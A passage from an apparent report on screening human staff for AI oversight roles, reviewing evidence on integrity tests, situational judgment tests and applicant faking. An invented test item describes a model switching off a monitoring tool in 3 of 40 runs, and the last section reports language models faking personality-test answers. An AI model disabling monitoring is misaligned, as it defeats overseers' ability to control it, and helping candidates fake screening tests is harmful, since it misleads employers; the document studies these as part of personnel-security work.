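The 2012 findings drew two critical replies in the same journal. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) objected that the original analysis used only part of the available data and included some scales that were not integrity tests. They also criticised how it handled statistical corrections and said it failed to separate the effects of test type, study design and outcome simultaneously. They argued that bias was only one possible explanation for the gap between publishers' results and those of others.

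That last objection is fair, since publishers might have access to bigger employers, better records or better tests, and any of these could legitimately raise a correlation. But if a test performs half as well when someone other than its publisher evaluates it, a buyer would be wise to plan on the lower figure until the publisher can show what explains the gap.

The test publishers also replied, in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They agreed that the new results confirmed a meaningful link between integrity tests and counterproductive behaviour. But they complained that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had focused too much on job performance, which the tests were not mainly built to predict. They also objected that whole classes of evidence had been left out, including laboratory experiments, comparisons between contrasted groups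 such as offenders and non-offenders, and studies that track a whole workplace over time.

Their objection about emphasis is reasonable, because the 0.15 figure is for predicting job performance, not misconduct. Their complaint about the missing evidence is weaker. If a chain of shops starts testing applicants and its stock losses fall, the tests may be the cause, but so may other changes, such as new cameras or a new manager. Ones and colleagues themselves wrote in 1992 that such findings alone do not make a convincing case for a test's validity in hiring.

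Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) answered both groups in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*. They had reviewed the studies behind the 1993 estimate that they could obtain, and found that only about 30% met their standards. Some kinds of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results. For example, studies that compared questionnaires with lie-detector results produced corrected validities of up to 0.80, but these are little evidence about conduct because a lie detector does not record what anyone did at work.

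In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Paul Sackett and Neal Schmitt (2012) tried to find out why the two meta-analyses differed. They compared the two on the same kind of study, those that tested applicants, followed them afterwards and did not rely on their own reports. They judged that the gap was unlikely to be explained by the stricter entry rules, the statistical corrections or chance differences in which studies each team included. This makes the 30% figure somewhat less important, since a lower standard of evidence in 1993 would have been the natural explanation. Sackett and Schmitt could not trace the cause because neither team had documented every result it used.

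Both sides agree that integrity tests have some predictive power but dispute how much. For a buyer, the most useful finding in the exchange may be that documentation is missing. A buyer could ask any publisher selling a test for oversight posts to provide every validation study it has run, including the failed ones.

### Range restriction

Statistical corrections account for much of the difference between a raw correlation and a headline figure. The most contentious correction is for range restriction, which shrinks a correlation when researchers can study only the people an employer hired.

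Suppose a bank gives 1,000 applicants a test with a true validity of 0.30, meaning that scores correlate 0.30 with later conduct across all applicants. The bank hires the 500 with the highest scores. Their scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) only 60% as large as that of the full 1,000. When the bank compares scores with conduct a year later, this narrower spread lowers the correlation among the 500 to about 0.185. The test is as good as before, but the bank can't observe how the applicants it rejected would have behaved.

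The standard correction works backwards from the people the bank hired:

*r*(corrected) = *U* × *r* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1) × *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among those hired, and *U* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired. For the bank, *U* is 1/0.6, or 1.67. The numerator is 0.185 × 1.67, or 0.309, and the denominator is 1.03, so the result is again 0.30.

Ones and colleagues calculated their 1993 estimate of 0.41 in the same way. They started with a raw correlation of 0.25 and divided it by the square root of 0.52, the reliability of the supervisors' ratings, which was low because supervisors disagree about the same employee. This gave 0.35. Correcting for range restriction with a *U* of 1.23 raised it to 0.41. The range correction is legitimate, because an employer choosing among all its applicants wants the unrestricted figure. But its accuracy depends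 on the value of *U*, which most studies do not report.

### Sackett's revision and its critics

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists had been getting *U* wrong for decades. Researchers need the spread of scores among applicants to calculate *U*, and they usually have this only for predictive studies. They had applied the *U* from those studies to concurrent studies of existing staff, which make up about four in five validation studies.

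In a concurrent study, the employer chose its staff another way, such as by interview, before anyone took the test. This narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings and test scores correlate. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the correlation is 0.5 and the employer hires 30% of applicants, the spread of test scores among those hired is still about 90% of the spread among all applicants. Correcting for this should raise the estimated validity by about a tenth, but researchers had sometimes raised it by half or more. Removing the excess correction largely explains why the estimated validity of general mental ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

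The estimate for integrity tests also fell, from 0.41 to 0.31, but for a different reason. The 23 studies behind the old figure had all followed applicants, so Sackett and colleagues accepted that a correction was appropriate and raised the estimate to 0.44 using a better formula. They then averaged this with the estimate from comparable studies in the 2012 meta-analysis, which was 0.18 after correction. Each set of studies covered roughly 7,000 people. The 0.31 figure is therefore the midpoint of two estimates that nobody has reconciled, and the true value could easily be near either of them.

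Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, stress how much validity varies between settings. For integrity tests, the standard deviation of validity across settings is 0.20. If validities follow a bell curve, about one setting in ten would have a true validity below 0.05, where the test is nearly useless, and one in ten would have a validity above 0.57. Part of this spread comes from the difference between the two meta-analyses. Even so, the spread is much wider than Ones and colleagues' 1992 conclusion that validity held constant at 0.41 across workplaces would suggest.

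*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) rejects the advice not to correct concurrent studies for range restriction. It argues that an employer's original method of choosing staff may correlate highly with the new test, perhaps at 0.90, and that hiring fewer than 30% of applicants is not unusual. In such cases the restriction would be severe. Philip Roth also co-wrote the sceptical 2012 meta-analysis, so researchers' views on corrections do not simply depend on whether they favour integrity tests.

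In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. Where it is missing, they would rather have an estimate that is slightly too low than one that is far too high, and they think severe restriction is rare. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) objected that missing information about restriction does not show that there was none. They proposed estimating the spread of applicants' scores from national test norms, adjusted downwards.

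Oh and colleagues are right that, in general, an unknown correction should not be treated as zero. But the choice of correction formula matters little for integrity tests. They say the spread of personality scores among staff is usually around 90% of the spread among applicants, compared with about 70% for ability tests. Correcting for a 90% spread raises a validity of 0.15 to only 0.17. The revised estimate of 0.31 already includes corrections for restriction in both of its halves. The unexplained gap between 0.18 and 0.44 is many times larger than any difference the choice of formula could make.

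### Newer work on traits

Recent meta-analyses have added more about the traits behind misconduct than about integrity tests. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and found that psychopathy substantially increases counterproductive work behaviour, where an earlier meta-analysis had found only a weak link. The effect was mostly larger for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and reactive form, than for the cold and calculating primary form. It also varied with age, time in the organisation and rank. This result is stronger than Martin and Mercer's finding of a slightly higher insider risk, but both can be true because everyday misconduct, such as shouting at colleagues or missing shifts, is a different outcome from betrayal.

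A larger synthesis, *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), draws on 46 articles that cover more than 1,200 studies and 850,000 people. It found that the pattern of a person's Big Five traits, such as low agreeableness combined with some other trait, predicts aggression, theft, dishonesty and similar conduct better than the traits' general level does. An integrity test that adds everything into one total could therefore lose useful information, since two people with very different personalities can get the same total. Test publishers would still have to show that scoring by pattern predicts misconduct better in real hiring.

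### The criterion problem

The misconduct in these studies was mostly theft, absence, lateness, broken rules and disciplinary trouble. Of the 665 coefficients in the 1993 collection, 503 came from service industries, mainly supermarkets, department stores and other shops. The broad measures of misconduct combined serious acts with trivial ones, and some are much easier to predict than others. Absence, for example, is more predictable than theft. A test could therefore have a fairly high coefficient largely because it predicts minor misconduct such as lateness.

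Developers worry about an evaluator who leaves out a bad test run, or an engineer who sabotages a monitoring system and hides the evidence. Ones and colleagues' 1993 estimates had no separate category for such acts. The closest was theft, which is also deliberate and concealed, and integrity tests predicted it with a validity of 0.13.

The data included very few jobs in which experts could conceal what they do. The estimates were higher for complex jobs, at 0.46 for performance and 0.68 for counterproductive behaviour. Ones and colleagues had expected the opposite, because clever people might be better at faking answers and hiding misconduct. This is the most encouraging evidence for using the tests on technical staff, but it is thin. The performance figure rests on 754 people and the misconduct figure on 2,246. The misconduct figure also combines employees' own admissions with outside measures,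 and admissions inflate the result elsewhere. The researchers called their explanation for the pattern purely speculative.

The motives also differ. Sackett separates misconduct that people start for its own rewards, such as greed or excitement, from misconduct that responds to a real or imagined injustice, such as taking revenge after a missed promotion. Integrity tests could plausibly predict both, since self-control restrains the first and a calm temper restrains the second. Softening a safety finding because the boss wants good news fits neither category. The person who does it may be punctual, loyal and respectful of authority, and would probably score well. A test that counts past trouble with authority against candidates might even give this person a higher score than a colleague who would have refused to soften the finding.

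Honesty also depends on the setting. Sackett asks his audience to consider taking $20 from a friend's wallet, a cash drawer, a cash machine, or a wallet lying in the street, or keeping it when a shop assistant gives them too much change. Many people who would never steal from a friend might keep the change. Similarly, an engineer who has never stolen from the office might persuade herself that a failed test run was a fluke and leave it out of her report. Findings about theft from cash drawers may therefore not apply to how honestly she reports test results.

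Researchers could get more relevant evidence about AI overseers by studying people who falsify technical records, such as inspectors who sign for checks they never made or laboratory staff who alter measurements. Repeating the inspection or rerunning the sample later can expose at least some of this misconduct. A developer would learn more from a few hundred of these people than from another ten thousand cashiers.

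## Situational judgment tests and how well they predict conduct

Situational judgment tests (SJTs) resemble overseers' decisions more closely than integrity tests do, because candidates respond to a workplace dilemma, such as whether an evaluator should leave out a bad test run. But an SJT is a method of measurement, as the US National Academies point out, and employers use SJTs to assess teamwork, leadership and many other qualities besides honesty. Evidence that one SJT predicts good team leadership is therefore not evidence that a different SJT predicts honesty in evaluators.

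### How designers build an SJT

Test designers usually begin by asking people who know the job to describe times when someone handled a difficult situation well or badly, then turn the best stories into short dilemmas. In *Evaluating the validity of an integrity-based situational judgement test*, Husbands, Rodgerson and colleagues (2015) used interviews with academic and clinical staff to write an integrity test for applicants to Dundee Medical School, with ten dilemmas and five responses to each.

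The responses can be harder to write than the dilemma, because a response that nobody would choose gives the employer no information. de Leng, Stegers‐Jager and colleagues (2018), in *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*, based theirs on psychological theory and interviews. The desirable responses reflect the trait of honesty-humility, and the undesirable ones reflect cognitive distortions, which are self-serving excuses for bad conduct, such as blaming someone else. Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues, in *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests*, describe a format that takes less work to develop, because the candidate rates a single action from a real incident and experts need not write alternatives.

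The designers also need a scoring key. Most ask a panel of experts to rate each response, and give points to candidates who agree with the panel. Others derive the key from data by giving the test to a large group, tracking their conduct, and awarding the most points for the responses that the best-behaved people chose. A data-based key does not depend on expert opinion, but it requires conduct records for hundreds of people and reproduces any faults in those records. If a company disciplines staff for going over a manager's head, a data-based key will take points off candidates who approve of doing so.

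### "Should" and "would"

Some situational judgment tests ask what you should do, and others ask what you would do. McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues (2007), in *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity*, found that "should" makes the test more like a test of knowledge and mental ability, while "would" makes it more like a personality questionnaire. In principle, "would" is the better question for an oversight post, because a reviewer may know that she should report a finding but also that she tends to give in when her manager is annoyed.

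A candidate who wants the job has little reason to admit that they would act differently from how they should. In *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, researchers gave 2,184 applicants to medical college the same dilemmas and randomly assigned them to answer either "What would you do?" or "What should you do?" Average scores barely differed between the two groups, although they had differed in earlier studies of people with nothing at stake. Most applicants probably read "would" as "should". Asking what candidates should do is also fairer, because it does not invite honest candidates to admit a weakness that their rivals will hide.

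### An item for an oversight post

Here is an invented item:

*You review safety tests at an AI developer. In 3 of 40 test runs, a new model switched off a monitoring tool that it had instructions to leave alone. The company plans to release the model tomorrow. Your manager thinks there was a mistake in the test setup. He asks you to take the finding out of your report and look into it next week. Rate each response from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate).*

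Suppose that three experts rate the responses, and the designer uses the middle rating as the key.

| Response | Outside evaluator | Security officer | Release manager | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Take the finding out and rerun the test next week. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Keep the finding in, add the manager's objection, and tell him you have done so. | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C. Move the finding to an appendix and say that the setup may have been faulty. | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
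| D. Keep the finding in and send the report straight to the committee that decides on the release, without telling your manager. | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The experts agree about A and B but have reasonable grounds to disagree about the rest. The release manager thinks an appendix keeps the facts on record without alarming people about what may be a fault in the test. The outside evaluator expects a busy committee to read only the first page, so she thinks an appendix would hide the finding. She also approves of D, because the manager has already tried to remove the finding and the committee meets tomorrow. The security officer would speak to the manager first and go over his head only if he refused.

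For each of the four responses, a candidate gets 3 points for matching the key and loses a point for each step away from it, so the maximum is 12. Anna rates the responses 1, 4, 1 and 4, as the outside evaluator did, and scores 9. Ben rates them 1, 4, 3 and 1, as the release manager did, and scores 10. If a second outside evaluator who shares the first one's views replaces the release manager on the panel, the key becomes 1, 4, 1 and 4. Anna then scores 12 and Ben scores 7 with the same answers as before.

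Test designers often drop responses that divide the experts. Here that would leave only A and B, which nearly every candidate would get right. A developer would learn more by keeping C and D, but it would first have to decide what it wants a reviewer to do when a manager objects. It should not decide this alone, since the public might prefer Anna.

### Validity across jobs

*Use of situational judgment tests to predict job performance* (McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues, 2001) pooled 102 validity coefficients from 10,640 people and estimated the tests' validity as predictors of job performance at 0.34. A 2007 meta-analysis with more than twice as many people estimated it at 0.26. Sackett and colleagues also gave 0.26 in their 2023 revision, for tests that ask what people should do and for those that ask what they would do.

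The average validity of situational judgment tests (SJTs) is lower than the 0.31 for integrity tests, but it varies less between settings. In about nine settings in ten, true validity would be above 0.13 for "should" tests and above 0.11 for "would" tests, compared with 0.05 for integrity tests. An employer who chooses an SJT is therefore less likely to end up with a nearly useless test. Sackett and colleagues also found that methods designed around a specific job, such as tests of job knowledge, tend to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. This favours writing dilemmas about AI oversight over buying a general test.

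These estimates are for overall job performance, which is a poor measure of honesty. *Situational Judgment Tests* (Christian, Edwards and Bradley, 2010) sorted SJTs by what they measured and found that most assessed leadership or interpersonal skills. The estimated validity was 0.38 for tests of teamwork and 0.28 for leadership. A reviewer who is excellent at teamwork might be more willing than others to drop a finding that upsets the team.

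### Evidence from medical schools

Medical schools provide the evidence closest to this use because they want honest students, test thousands of applicants, and record misconduct for years afterwards.

*Situational judgement test validity for selection* (Webster, Paton and colleagues, 2020) pooled 50 results from 26 studies of medical selection. It estimated an average correlation of 0.32 between scores on situational judgment tests (SJTs) and the outcomes each study measured, with individual results ranging from 0.04 to 0.72. Correlations were about 0.2 higher on average for qualified doctors seeking further training than for applicants to medical school. Some studies followed people for between one and nine years, but others compared the SJT with an interview or a simulated consultation in the same selection round. Applicants who do well on both the SJT and the interview can raise the average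 correlation regardless of how they later behave.

Tiffin, Sanger and colleagues (2022), in *Situational judgement test performance and subsequent misconduct in medical students*, tested how well an SJT predicted misconduct itself. They studied 6,910 students at 36 British medical schools who had taken an admissions SJT in 2013, and followed nearly all of them for at least four years. Only two schools gave the SJT any weight in admissions that year, so range restriction affected the study less than most. The schools disciplined 210 students, about 3%. The odds of disciplinary action were 20% lower for each standard deviation increase in SJT score.

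| Score band | Students admitted | Share disciplined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 1,975 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3,075 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1,640 | 3.8% |
| 4 (lowest) | 215 | 6.0% |

Students in the lowest band were three times as likely to face discipline as those in the highest. But the lowest band was so small that it held only about 15 of the 210 disciplined students. If one disciplined student and one other student were picked at random, the disciplined student would have the lower score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

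Tiffin and colleagues also simulated how the applicants who never got in would have behaved. In the simulation, rejecting everyone in the lowest band would have kept out 145 people who would later have faced discipline, along with 1,380 who would not. It would still have let in about four-fifths of those who would later have faced discipline. The results are not favorable to the test, even though the body that runs it partly funded the study and the lead author had worked on research with the firm that designs it.

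A smaller study suggests that the timing of the test matters. Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues (2025), in *Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training*, compared the scores of 705 Nottingham students on three SJTs, which most of them took at application, at the end of the second year and near graduation. About 65 of the students had a recorded lapse in professional conduct. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the second-year test had 36% lower odds of a lapse, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for grades and mental ability. For the admissions test, the odds were 15% lower, which could have been due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out the 20% drop found in the national study.

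The second-year result may reflect diligence as much as honesty. The test was an exam on standards the school had taught, so hard-working students would tend to do well. They would probably also have fewer lapses in "knowledge, skills and development", the category that made up most of the recorded lapses. The researchers also counted lapses from all of medical school, so some may have come before the test and influenced the answers.

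Even so, the finding fits poorly with standard hiring advice. QIC-WD's *Situational Judgment Tests*, a guide for child welfare agencies, recommends leaving out anything that new staff will learn on the job. This is fair to applicants, but it would remove much of the useful material from a test for AI evaluators, such as questions about what to do with an unexplained test run.

Newer tests let candidates write or record their own answers. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* (MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues, 2026) pooled 100 results from 27 studies of this format and found an average correlation of 0.22 between test scores and outcomes. The correlation was 0.32 when the outcome closely matched what the test measured and 0.17 when it did not. Only seven of the 100 outcomes measured behaviour or professionalism. The lead author works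 for Acuity Insights, which makes a widely used test of this kind. The gap between 0.32 and 0.17 suggests that a developer should judge an oversight SJT against something specific, such as whether reviewers' reports match the test logs, rather than against general performance ratings.

### Answering without the dilemma

Candidates may not need to read the situation to answer many of the items in a situational judgment test. In *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, Krumm, Lievens and colleagues compared scores with and without the situation descriptions. In the first of three studies, they gave 436 students and working adults a commercial teamwork test with 35 items. Some people got the full test, and others saw only the response options. Across the three studies, removing the situation made no significant difference to scores on between 43% and 71% of the items.

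In the third study, people thought aloud as they answered the questions with the dilemmas removed. High scorers relied on general rules about what works. Some psychologists call these implicit trait policies, or beliefs about how effective it is to be, say, agreeable or conscientious. People acquire them more from parents and school than from a particular job. This could explain a result in *A Cross-sectional Study of Current Doctors’ Performance*, where practising doctors averaged 65.2% on the SJT section of a medical admissions test and lay people averaged 63.6%. Professors did no better than doctors in training.

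Other researchers defended the dilemmas. Rockstuhl and colleagues (2015) asked candidates what the people in a filmed scene were thinking and feeling, and how they themselves would respond. The candidates' answers about those thoughts and feelings helped predict performance. On this view, judging situations matters, but an ordinary SJT never explicitly asks candidates to do it.

Schäpers, Mussel and colleagues (2019), in *The role of situations in situational judgment tests*, tested whether removing the dilemmas from SJTs affects their validity even if scores hardly change. Removing them had no significant effect on how well the tests predicted overall job performance, but made the tests worse at predicting narrower outcomes, such as how well people adapt to others. An employer who wants a generally good worker could therefore save money with a generic test. Honest reporting under pressure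 is a narrow outcome, however, so a test for AI overseers should probably keep its dilemmas.

The right answer should also depend on the situation described. Without reading the dilemma in the monitoring tool item, a candidate could guess that removing a finding from a report is wrong. Suppose the manager produces a log proving that the tool crashed before the model touched it. Reporting that the model switched the tool off would now be false, and a candidate who follows the rule "never remove a finding" would get the item wrong. Krumm and colleagues found early signs that the situation matters more when items test job knowledge and when the right response depends on rules specific to the context.

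### Knowing the right action and taking it

Webster and colleagues describe the knowledge that SJTs measure as necessary for good conduct but not sufficient. *Evaluating professionalism in medical undergraduates using selected response questions* likewise argues that knowing the ethical course does not show that someone intends to follow it. The knowledge is still worth testing, because an evaluator who sees nothing wrong with hiding a result in an appendix will do it even without pressure.

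Most candidates for an oversight post will know that they should refuse the manager, or a chatbot can tell them, so the test cannot separate those who would stand firm from those who would give in. Refusing has no consequences in a test, but at work the manager decides on the reviewer's promotion, her colleagues have spent months on the release, and it may be late in the evening. The medical studies do not show how well an SJT predicts behaviour under this kind of pressure, because their records do not separate students who broke a rule alone from those who gave in to someone senior. An SJT can predict misconduct slightly better than chance, but there is no good evidence that it predicts who will resist a manager.

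A role-play might come closer to showing how candidates would really behave. An actor would play the manager, who argues, pleads and mentions the bonus, and assessors would score the report the candidate then writes. Candidates would still know they were being watched. The Nottingham results suggest that an ordinary SJT has a better use than screening applicants. A developer could give it to new reviewers after their training, discuss the answers with them, and find out who believes that a manager's doubts are reason enough to delete a result.

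## Faking and the use of chatbots to pass the tests

Integrity tests and situational judgment tests (SJTs) both rely on candidates' own answers, and candidates who want the job have a reason to fake them. Faking means answering so as to look better than one is, and it ranges from slight exaggeration to lying. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a 2025 white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, cites research in which 32% of respondents admitted exaggerating their good points on questionnaires and 15% admitted giving false answers. The true shares are probably higher, because someone who lies on a test may also lie in a survey about it.

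### Motive, knowledge and opportunity

A faker needs a motive, a good idea of which answer the employer wants, and an opportunity to give it. Applicants for an oversight post can easily have all three, and those a developer most needs to keep out are likely to have more of each than the others.

Someone sent by a foreign state to copy model weights needs this particular job and will prepare for the test, whereas an honest engineer who fails can work somewhere else. The desired answers are also easy to guess. Frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, and anyone who has read one knows that a reviewer should report a worrying result. An intelligence service could buy a commercial integrity test and have its recruit practise on it.

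Candidates' opportunity to fake depends on how far they can raise their scores without being caught. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, point out that people with the lowest honest scores have the most room to improve them. On a 100-point test, a scrupulous candidate whose honest score is 95 can gain only 5 points by lying, while a candidate whose honest score is 40 can gain 60.

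Some people have the motive and the chance to fake their answers but don't because they think it's wrong. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reviews research that found more faking in job interviews among people high in narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, and less among people high in honesty-humility. The qualities that would make someone a good overseer therefore put them at a disadvantage in the test.

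### How much people fake

In the simplest experiment, people take a personality test twice, once honestly and once as if they were the ideal job candidate. Viswesvaran and Ones pooled such studies in 1999. Their results show how much people can fake, though real applicants may hold back for fear of getting caught. In 2006, Birkeland and colleagues pooled studies that compared real applicants with non-applicants. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) gives both sets of results in standard deviations.

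| Trait | Rise when people were told to fake | Applicants' lead over non-applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.19 |

On conscientiousness, a typical person told to fake would outscore about 81% of people answering honestly, and a typical real applicant would outscore about 70% of non-applicants. Faking may not explain all of the applicants' higher scores, since applicants may also take the test more seriously or differ in other ways. Hu and Connelly (2021) reduced this problem by pooling studies that tested the same people both when a job depended on the result and when nothing depended on it. People scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on extraversion when they were applicants, according to ITB Academic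 Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026).

These figures are for personality questionnaires, but they are relevant to integrity tests because integrity scores mostly reflect conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and applicants inflate two of those three traits more than any others. Overt integrity tests may be even easier to fake, since anyone can see why an employer would ask whether most cashiers steal.

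SJTs seem harder to fake because the best response to a dilemma is less obvious. Hogrefe cites Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel (2005) for the view that SJTs are less vulnerable to faking than ordinary rating scales, and Peeters and Lievens (2005) for the finding that people can still fake them. The medical college experiment with "would" and "should" questions suggested that many candidates describe the ideal response even when asked what they would do.

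### Ten candidates for two posts

Some candidates fake a lot and others not at all, which can change how they rank. If every candidate inflated their score by half a standard deviation, the ranking would stay the same and the employer would lose nothing. Suppose a developer has ten candidates for two posts as evaluators, and that someone could later rate each candidate's conduct from 0 to 10. Candidates C and D exaggerate by five points each, and the rest answer honestly.

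| Candidate | Later conduct | Honest score | Score when C and D exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 86 | 86 |
| B | 8 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 4 | 83 | 88 |
| D | 4 | 82 | 87 |
| E | 4 | 76 | 76 |
| F | 4 | 70 | 70 |
| G | 3 | 62 | 62 |
| H | 6 | 45 | 45 |
| I | 3 | 38 | 38 |
| J | 5 | 28 | 28 |

When everyone answers honestly, the developer hires A and B, whose conduct averages 8.5. When C and D exaggerate, it hires them instead, and the average drops to 4. Choosing at random would have given 5. Yet the correlation between scores and conduct across all ten candidates falls only from 0.34 to 0.30. The correlation reflects the whole range of scores, from 28 to 88, so a shift of five points hardly changes it, but a few points at the top determine who is hired. A validation study of several hundred people could easily miss a drop of 0.04 and report that faking had done no harm.

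Faking on personality tests can change who gets hired. Tett and Simonet describe a 2007 study by Griffith and colleagues that retested applicants about six months after they were hired. Some scored lower on conscientiousness the second time, and the employer would have hired a substantially different group if it had used these presumably more honest scores.

Hogrefe recommends using personality tests to reject the lowest 10% to 20% of candidates rather than to pick the best, and ITB Academic Tests gives similar advice. In the example, H, I and J stay at the bottom whether or not C and D exaggerate, so the fakers push nobody out at that stage, but they also pass. A recruit coached by a foreign state would be very unlikely to finish in the bottom fifth, so this policy makes a test fairer to honest candidates without making it much better at catching dangerous ones.

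### The view that faking matters little

Some psychologists think employers should stop worrying about faking. Hogan and colleagues argue that people manage their reputations at work as much as in a test. In 2007 they reported that rejected applicants who took the same test again six months later barely raised their scores. Tett and Simonet, who think faking is a serious problem, cite two later studies in which applicants' scores rose considerably on a second attempt.

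A related argument is that faking takes skill, since the candidate has to work out what other people want and provide it. Hollenbeck, another psychologist on this side, gives the example of Disney staff, who have to keep smiling while children stamp on their feet. Some evidence supports this view. In a 2015 study by Ingold and colleagues, people who faked more on a personality test later got better performance ratings from their supervisors.

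This argument is reasonable for a theme park, but in an oversight post, someone who is good at sensing what the boss wants to hear, and willing to say it, might soften a finding and get a high rating from their supervisor for doing so. Faking seems less harmless when researchers look at misconduct instead of ratings. Tett and Simonet cite a 2011 study by Peterson and colleagues in which people who faked more on a conscientiousness scale also reported or showed more counterproductive work behaviour.

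Faking also makes tests less accurate. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues' *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* compared 80 pairs of samples, with one group in each pair answering honestly and the other having a reason to fake. Validity in the second group was 64% to 72% of validity in the first, depending on the trait. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues' *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* found a larger loss in matched samples, where validity was 0.27 when little depended on the result and 0.12 when a job did. The gap was smaller in unmatched studies, which covered about 77,000 people, with validity of 0.17 when little was at stake and 0.13 when a job was.

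*Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) concludes that faking lowers the tests' validity but leaves them with a meaningful ability to predict. The revised validity estimate of 0.31 for integrity tests comes from studies of job applicants, so it already includes the effect of ordinary faking and should not be reduced again to account for it. But none of those applicants had a modern chatbot, and few can have been coached by an intelligence service.

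### Warnings, lie scales and forced choice

The cheapest countermeasure is a warning that the employer can detect dishonest answers or will disqualify people who give them. Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2024) pooled 34 studies in *Comparing the efficacy of faking warning types in preemployment personality tests* and found that warnings reduced faking by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. That would be a useful reduction, since applicants typically inflate their conscientiousness by half a standard deviation. But warnings worked least well in recruitment settings and with people who were not university students, and most hiring involves both. Warnings can also frighten honest but anxious candidates. An employer that claims it can detect all faking would also be lying to candidates, because no test can do this.

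Lie scales contain flattering statements that are true of almost no one, such as "I have never lied in my life", and agreement is counted as a sign of faking. Conscientious and agreeable people agree with such statements more often, perhaps because the statements are nearly true of them, so a lie scale can penalise the people an employer wants. Hogrefe reports that using these scales to correct personality scores does not meaningfully improve prediction and sometimes makes it worse. Another method is to ask candidates whether they recognise various people, places and things, some of which are invented. Cleverer people tend to claim to recognise more of the invented items, so this method could also exclude good candidates.

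Forced-choice tests make candidates pick between statements that sound about equally good, such as "I check my work twice" and "I stay calm when people shout", so they can't claim both virtues. The meta-analysis *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019) found that scores on such tests rose by only 0.06 standard deviations when the stakes were high, though they rose more on traits relevant to the job.

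A test that is harder to fake is not necessarily a better predictor. Huber and colleagues gave 652 people, nearly all employed, either ordinary rating scales or a forced-choice test. Some first answered honestly and then tried to look like ideal candidates, while others had only a small incentive to fake. The forced-choice test substantially reduced score inflation, but when people faked, it retained no more validity than the ordinary scales. Faking seemed to strengthen the ordinary scales' correlation with outcomes while making them worse measures of personality. Several of those outcomes were participants' own reports of their conduct and grades, which tend to inflate such correlations.

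The most discouraging result for oversight posts is that a forced-choice format did not reduce faking at all in a test of traits such as narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy (Valone and Meade, 2024, *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*). Valone and Meade wrote the test following the best available practice and asked people to answer like an ideal job applicant. One likely reason for the result is that it is hard to write a statement that only a callous person would choose but that still sounds attractive to everyone else.

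Forced choice also makes it harder to compare candidates. Choosing the statement about checking work raises the score for carefulness and lowers the score for calmness. Under simple scoring, someone who is very careful and very calm can get the same profile as someone who has little of either trait. *It's All Relative*, which compared forced-choice and ordinary measures in 49 samples, found that this problem is considerably worse in some tests than in others.

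### Timing, supervision and facts that someone can check

Test software can record how long a candidate takes over each question and whether they leave the test window. Researchers are trying to use this data to detect fakers, and *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) builds a statistical model of faking from response times. Hogrefe, whose testing platform records such data, concedes that the data cannot prove anything about an individual. A candidate who pauses for a minute may be consulting a chatbot or reading the question carefully, as a good reviewer should.

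Supervised testing in a room without phones or laptops is the most dependable way to stop candidates from getting outside help, but candidates who already know which answers to give can still fake them. A developer hiring a few dozen overseers could easily afford to supervise every test, while a supermarket chain with thousands of applicants could not.

Employers can also ask about facts they can check. Hogrefe contrasts the statement "I take on extra work" with asking how many hours of overtime the candidate worked last month. A developer hiring an evaluator might ask, "Describe a time when you reported a result that your manager disputed. Who else saw the report?" A liar would have to invent a report and name a witness, whom the developer could phone. But much of this work is confidential, so an honest candidate may be unable to answer. The question also favours people who have had a difficult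 manager, since others may never have had to stand firm.

### Chatbots that answer the test

Until recently, a candidate who wanted to fake well had to understand the job and match each answer to it, and some people were much better at this than others. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie tested whether language models could do this for them by giving models a job description, asking for ideal answers to personality items, and comparing the scores with those of students told to fake. OpenAI's GPT models were particularly good at raising their scores, and in several cases they beat the students on traits such as conscientiousness.

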